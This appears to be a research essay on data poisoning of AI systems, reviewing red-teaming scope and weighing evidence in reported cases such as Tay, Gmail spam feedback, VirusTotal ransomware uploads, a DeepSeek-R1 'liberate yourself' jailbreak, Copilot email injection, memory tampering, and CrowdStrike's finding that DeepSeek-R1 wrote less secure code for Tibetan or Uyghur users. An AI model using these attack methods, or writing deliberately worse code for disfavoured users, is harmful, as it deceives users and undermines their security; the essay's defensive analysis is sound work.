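Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming has narrowed to finding flaws in models that companies have already built. They want red teams to start before anyone writes code and continue until the system goes out of service. At the data stage, a red team would examine how the company collects and stores data, who can change it and whether anyone can trace its source. During development, it would examine outside software and the training process. Similarly, Bastian calls the field "overly focused on the model" in SIGNAL Media's *DOD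 Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

The criticism is hard to dispute for data poisoning, because testing one finished model doesn't reveal how easily someone could poison the next. Majumdar and colleagues offer less evidence for their remedy. They don't compare broader and narrower red-team exercises, or report a poisoning attempt that a broader one caught and a narrower one missed. They also acknowledge that methods from ordinary computer security may not transfer to AI.

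Testing a whole pipeline also takes a lot of computing time, mainly because of the retraining. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov needed 8 to 10 minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so the 27 models of an audit take about four hours on one graphics card. An ImageNet model took about 170 minutes, so an audit takes about 77 hours. Their search for better settings used another 459 models. At 170 minutes each, those would take about 54 days on one card, or six days on the nine they had, although they stopped unpromising ImageNet runs early. A company whose model takes months to train on thousands of processors cannot repeat the training 27 times.

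The results of Souly and colleagues give some support for using small models to stand in for large ones. In their tests, planting the gibberish backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents in a 600-million-parameter model as in one more than 20 times larger. A red team might therefore learn something useful about a large model from a small one that costs less to train, as long as it counts poisoned documents instead of measuring their percentage of the training data. It would still be guessing about models well beyond 13 billion parameters, and about behaviour that a small model cannot learn.

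Another drawback of pipeline exercises is the access they require. An outside tester can examine a finished model through an ordinary account, but testing the pipeline involves giving outsiders access to customers' data, suppliers' contracts and unreleased work. A company could use its own staff instead, but they may share its assumptions about which sources are safe.

Part of the exercise requires no retraining. A red team can send harmless marked files through the normal intake, track how far they get, and remove them before training begins. This tests the filters and reviewers at little cost. If neither stops the files, the company knows that an attacker's data could get at least that far. It would still have to train a model to find out how the data could affect it.

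## Poisoning found in deployed systems, and how it came to light

Testers who plant poison know it is there, but when a deployed system misbehaves, investigators first have to establish whether anyone altered its training data, which they often don't have. The questions for each reported case are whether the training data changed, whether someone changed it on purpose, who noticed and how, how long that took, and how good the evidence is.

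### Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. Tay was supposed to get better at conversation by talking to the public, but it soon posted racist and other offensive messages. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), and its vice president Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users.

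MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, classes the attack on Tay as data poisoning. According to ATLAS, Tay was trained on its conversations, and attackers used a "repeat after me" command to fill that training data with offensive language. Tay then repeated the language to people who had not asked for it. But PCWorld reported that Lee did not explain how the attack worked, and that many people believed the "repeat after me" explanation.

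A program that repeats a user's words on command has not necessarily learned anything from them. Only the offensive tweets that nobody had dictated could be signs of poisoning, and outsiders cannot trace those to particular training examples. So there is strong evidence that people attacked Tay, but weaker evidence that they did it by changing what the model learned.

People noticed the attack without a detector because Tay's tweets were public. Testing before the launch had not prevented it. Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) quotes Lee's statement that Microsoft had built in a lot of filtering and stress-tested Tay under various conditions.

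### False reports to Gmail

Gmail's spam filter learns from users' reports that messages in their spam folder are not spam. According to Google's account in *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their own spam as legitimate, hoping to shift the filter's boundary between spam and legitimate mail. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

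This is the clearest case of outsiders deliberately poisoning training data for profit. Google runs the service, so it can see which accounts send the reports and what they have in common. But Bursztein does not say how Google spotted the four attempts, how long that took, or whether any of them changed the filter's decisions.

He recommends three safeguards. One is to limit how much of the training data any small group of users can supply. Another is to run the newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same email and compare their decisions. The last is to keep a fixed set of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. These checks are suited to catching an attacker who wants to get a lot of spam through, because success would change many of the filter's decisions, but they would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

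Bursztein also counts false feedback against other people as data poisoning. His example is from 2017, when a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. This is data poisoning in the usual sense only if a model is trained on the ratings, which lower the app's score either way.

### Mutant ransomware on VirusTotal

VirusTotal is a website where people upload suspicious files and security companies share samples. Researchers at McAfee, an antivirus company, noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment. They found that someone had uploaded many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time, according to AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023), an entry in a database of AI vulnerabilities.

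The samples contained equivalent text strings, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. They also had the same compile time, the timestamp a program receives when it is built. Separately built programs would normally have different compile times. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool called metame to turn one real sample into many variants, some of which did not run.

*added VirusTotal case-study*, a fuller version of the record, reports that several security vendors began to classify the files as that ransomware family even though most of the files would not work. It concludes that the files poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognise the family. If so, a model might learn to flag harmless files that share the variants' features.

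The evidence for the uploads is good, but neither version of the record identifies a model that trained on the files or shows that any model got worse. The uploader's motive is also unknown. It may have been to corrupt the vendors' models, or just to find out which variants the vendors' products would catch. McAfee's researchers found the files through clues that have little to do with machine learning, such as upload dates and timestamps. A defender with only a vendor's finished model would not have had those clues.

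### Jailbreak text and DeepSeek-R1

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to break its developer's rules. A well-known jailbreak writer who goes by Pliny the Liberator keeps a public collection of them on the code-sharing site GitHub. In January 2025, users found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, running without internet access, would drop its restrictions if they asked it to research what Pliny says about "liberating" AI models and then liberate itself.

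In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) call this a confirmed case of data poisoning. They argue that DeepSeek must have collected Pliny's jailbreaks as training data, and that the model learned from them how to bypass its own safeguards. They put the delay at about six months, based on a prediction that participants in an online discussion made in July 2024, not on records of when DeepSeek collected the text.

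The model may well have been trained on Pliny's collection, since developers gather a lot of text from GitHub. But the only evidence is that the prompt worked, and it may have worked because it instructs the model to break its rules. DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak anyway. In jailbreaking tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the most secure one complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China's DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky*.

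Figueroa and Pliny don't report replacing Pliny's name with an invented one to see whether the prompt still worked. Nor do they report testing whether the model could recite distinctive passages from the collection, much as Microsoft's scanner gets models to repeat their poisoned examples. These simple checks would have made their case stronger. An independent test would also be useful because one of them wrote the text that supposedly did the poisoning.

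It is also unclear whether this was an attack on the training data. Pliny published the jailbreaks for people to use, and a developer who collects them by accident has bad training data whether or not Pliny intended that.

### Articles written for language models

Someone who wants chatbots to repeat a political claim can publish it on many websites and wait for developers to collect the pages. Researchers suspect the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian sites, of doing this. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims roughly a third of the time, and that some chatbots linked to the network's articles.

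Given the links, the chatbots may have found the articles through a web search while answering, so their training data may have been clean. A better test would turn off web search and compare versions of a model from before and after the articles appeared. If only the later version repeated a claim, the claim was probably in its training data, though perhaps from a different website.

| Case | Did training data change? | Deliberate? | Who noticed, and how | Delay | Evidence |
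|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Probably | Yes, according to Microsoft | Users and Microsoft, from public tweets | Less than 16 hours | Strong for an attack, weaker for poisoning |
| Gmail | Spammers sent false reports; effect on the filter unknown | Yes | Google, by unstated means | Not stated | The company's own account |
| VirusTotal | Shared samples changed; effect on models unknown | Someone made the files on purpose, for unknown reasons | McAfee, from a rise in reports | Not stated | Strong for the uploads, weak for the effect |
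| Jailbreak text in DeepSeek-R1 | Unconfirmed | The author posted it openly; aim unclear | Users, by trying a prompt | About six months, by the claimants' estimate | Weak |
| Pravda network | Unconfirmed | Suspected | Outside researchers, from chatbots' answers | Unknown | Weak for training data |

### Attacks that are not data poisoning

Lists of poisoning incidents are often longer than this one because they include attacks that did not alter the training data. For example, the AI security company Lakera includes another of Pliny's jailbreaks, used on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, among the poisoning incidents of 2025. But The Stack quotes Pliny as saying that the prompt used the model's search tool to fetch text seeded on the internet months earlier. By that account, the text reached the model through search rather than training.

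In 2024, the security company Zenity showed how a similar attack could work against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that looks up documents and emails. According to MITRE ATLAS, the researchers sent an email containing false bank details, and the assistant gave those details to a user who wanted to make a payment.

An attacker can also tamper with an assistant's memory, as Microsoft's red team did with an email assistant. In *Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (2026), researchers stored false preferences for insecure coding practices. They picked out 17 programming requests that ChatGPT answered with secure code before the change and vulnerable code afterwards, and 14 such requests for Google's Gemini. Someone who saw only the vulnerable code might wrongly suspect poisoned training data.

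Some attacks on people who use machine learning software rely on ordinary malware and don't depend on anything a model has learned. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer as soon as someone loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner missed them because it needed to read a whole file, and these files seemed to have been deliberately damaged so that the malware ran before the loading failed. In another case in MITRE ATLAS, someone uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository under the name torchtriton, which is also the name of a package that the machine learning library PyTorch uses. The malicious package copied password files and other data from developers' machines.

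Insiders can also sabotage training without touching the data. In October 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with a research team's model training. It later sued him, alleging that he had manipulated code.

Researchers' demonstrations can also be mistaken for real attacks. In PoisonGPT (2023), the company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open model to make it give a false answer about the first person on the moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name that resembled the original developer's. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a model trained to add backdoors to some of the code it writes. Both show only that such attacks are possible.

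MITRE ATLAS labels each case as an incident or an exercise, but companies don't always follow its labels. Trend Micro, a security company, describes one case it contributed as based on "a real-world data poisoning attack", while ATLAS classes it as an exercise. Trend Micro's researchers had found over 8,000 badly protected online software repositories, about 70% of which let outsiders change their contents. Some held AI models that an attacker could have altered, but ATLAS does not report that anyone did.

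Sometimes a developer can rule out poisoning by looking at its own system. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced hateful posts on X. xAI attributed the posts to instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the people it was replying to (explanation reproduced in Willison, 2025). Outsiders who saw only the posts could not have told whether such instructions or hateful training text had caused them.

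### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike, a US security company, reported trigger-like behaviour in a widely used model, DeepSeek-R1, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The researchers gave the model 50 programming tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography. They also told it whom the code was for, using 121 different descriptions, such as a financial institution based in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. These details were irrelevant to the tasks.

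The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts, and had another language model rate the security of every answer. A person checked 85 of the answers and found that the automatic rating had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. They ran the downloaded model themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

Without any political reference, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% of the answers had severe vulnerabilities. This is an increase of about eight percentage points, or 43%, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%. References to Uyghurs and to Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, sometimes after working out a detailed plan.

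The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. Each description accounts for 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers and all answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large for about two of the other 120 descriptions. CrowdStrike reports that several of the effects were statistically significant but does not say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. The fact that several related topics had the same effect is more persuasive. CrowdStrike also tested organisations run by the Islamic State but published no figure for them. That figure would help show whether the model reacts to Chinese politics in particular or to any customer with a bad reputation in its training data.

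CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that the company trained the model to follow Chinese political rules, and that the model learned to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things in general, which made it behave badly when those words appeared. In that case, the company would have shaped the training data on purpose, but without intending the insecure code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

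Experiments show that behaviour like this can arise without a planted trigger. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models seemed well behaved in standard tests but gave harmful answers when their instructions mentioned coding, and did so more often if more of the training data was insecure code. Nobody had chosen the coding instructions as a trigger. The experiment linked code to bad behaviour in general, the reverse of the association CrowdStrike found, so it makes CrowdStrike's explanation more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

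Political training can also leave traces in a model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies one pattern of internal activity in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Alibaba's Qwen3, and links both to agreement with the Chinese government. Anyone who compared these models with Western ones would find a real difference that no outside attacker caused.

A model's behaviour can also depend on who hosts it. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 answered a set of 100 questions on topics sensitive in China differently from other models, but the version hosted by Amazon did not. Both versions answered questions on US politics much like the other models. So a tester who finds suspicious behaviour has to record exactly which version produced it.

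In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran a similar test on four newer Chinese models and one American one, Claude Opus 4.6. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) summarises the results of more than 2,800 trials. Three of the Chinese models wrote code with more flaws when the user claimed to work for the US government, and one, Qwen3-Coder, produced about 130% more. Claude's code became more secure. But the fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, had the best overall security score, so a model's country of origin does not fully explain the results. Booz Allen says that its evidence does not show backdoors or deliberate insertion.

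Backdoor scanners might not flag R1's behaviour. Microsoft's scanner, for example, reacts only when the share of vulnerable code more than doubles, and the increase for Tibet was well below that. To establish poisoning, investigators would need to find training examples that link these topics to insecure code and identify who added them. The model weights that DeepSeek published are not enough to do this.

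### Official searches for backdoors in foreign models

The US government has given CAISI, a centre within NIST now called CAISSI, the job of looking for such behaviour. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says the centre's duties include assessing possible backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems.

The published findings of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation are mostly about subjects other than data poisoning. In 2025 the center compared three DeepSeek models with four US models on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. One of them was 12 times as likely as the US models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, and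 the DeepSeek models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the US models.

Neither of these shows that someone secretly planted a trigger. The first is a security weakness but not a backdoor, because any attacker who can get text into the model's input can exploit it. The second could well be the result of political training by the developer.

Later assessments of newer Chinese models measured their capabilities, and none of the findings cited here concerns a planted backdoor. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that model to be the most capable from China at its release in November 2025, though still behind the leading US models. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in 2026 CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier and GLM-5.2 level with a US model from about six months earlier.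 NIST also measured how well Kimi K3 could exploit software flaws.

The centre may know more than it publishes. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop releasing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The public assessment of GLM-5.2 came out after that, so the halt was not complete. A joint report on Chinese models from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which has a classified annex, warns that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that "ordinary evaluations may not detect".

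### No public record of a detector catching an attacker

There appears to be no public record of a red team, or a detector that came out of a competition, finding poison planted by an outside attacker. In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues call the threat of trojans "real and strategic". Sawers (2026), in *Trojan force*, describes the report as focusing on the hypothetical.

The detectors could not have helped much in the best-documented cases. Tay's attackers and Gmail's spammers wanted to change a system's general behaviour, and they planted no trigger for a scanner to find. People noticed the attack on Tay because its tweets were offensive, and they noticed another attack because reports of ransomware had suddenly increased. The Gmail attack may have been discovered in a similar way, though Google has not said.

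One possible reason for the lack of discoveries is that few attackers have tried to plant backdoors through training data. Malware in a model file works as soon as somebody opens the file, and text aimed at a search tool can work the same day. An attacker who poisons a language model's training data may have to wait months for the model's next version, without knowing whether the developer collected the text or the model learned from it. Spammers had an easier time with Gmail because they could report as much mail as they liked and then see whether their next messages got through.

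Another explanation for the scarcity of known cases is that hardly anyone is looking. Since October 2025, Hugging Face has shown its users the results of file scans by VirusTotal (2025), which can identify known malware but don't test how a model responds to a trigger. If one public model in 10,000 had a malicious backdoor, someone who scanned 1,000 of them with a perfect detector would still have about a 90% chance of finding nothing. An imperfect detector could also produce so many false alarms that a real backdoor would be hard to pick out.

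Some cases are probably kept secret. Google chose to describe the attacks on Gmail, but a company that finds poison in its own data may prefer to remove it quietly, and an intelligence agency may not want an attacker to know what it has found. Secrecy is a less convincing explanation for why few cases are known in open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Security companies are quick to publish when they find malware in shared model files, and would have good reason to do the same with a malicious backdoor.

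Attackers may also have succeeded without anyone noticing. A backdoor used once or twice could leave only what looks like an ordinary mistake, such as one fraudulent payment that a filter let through. The owner would have little reason to investigate the training data, and might replace the model a few months later.
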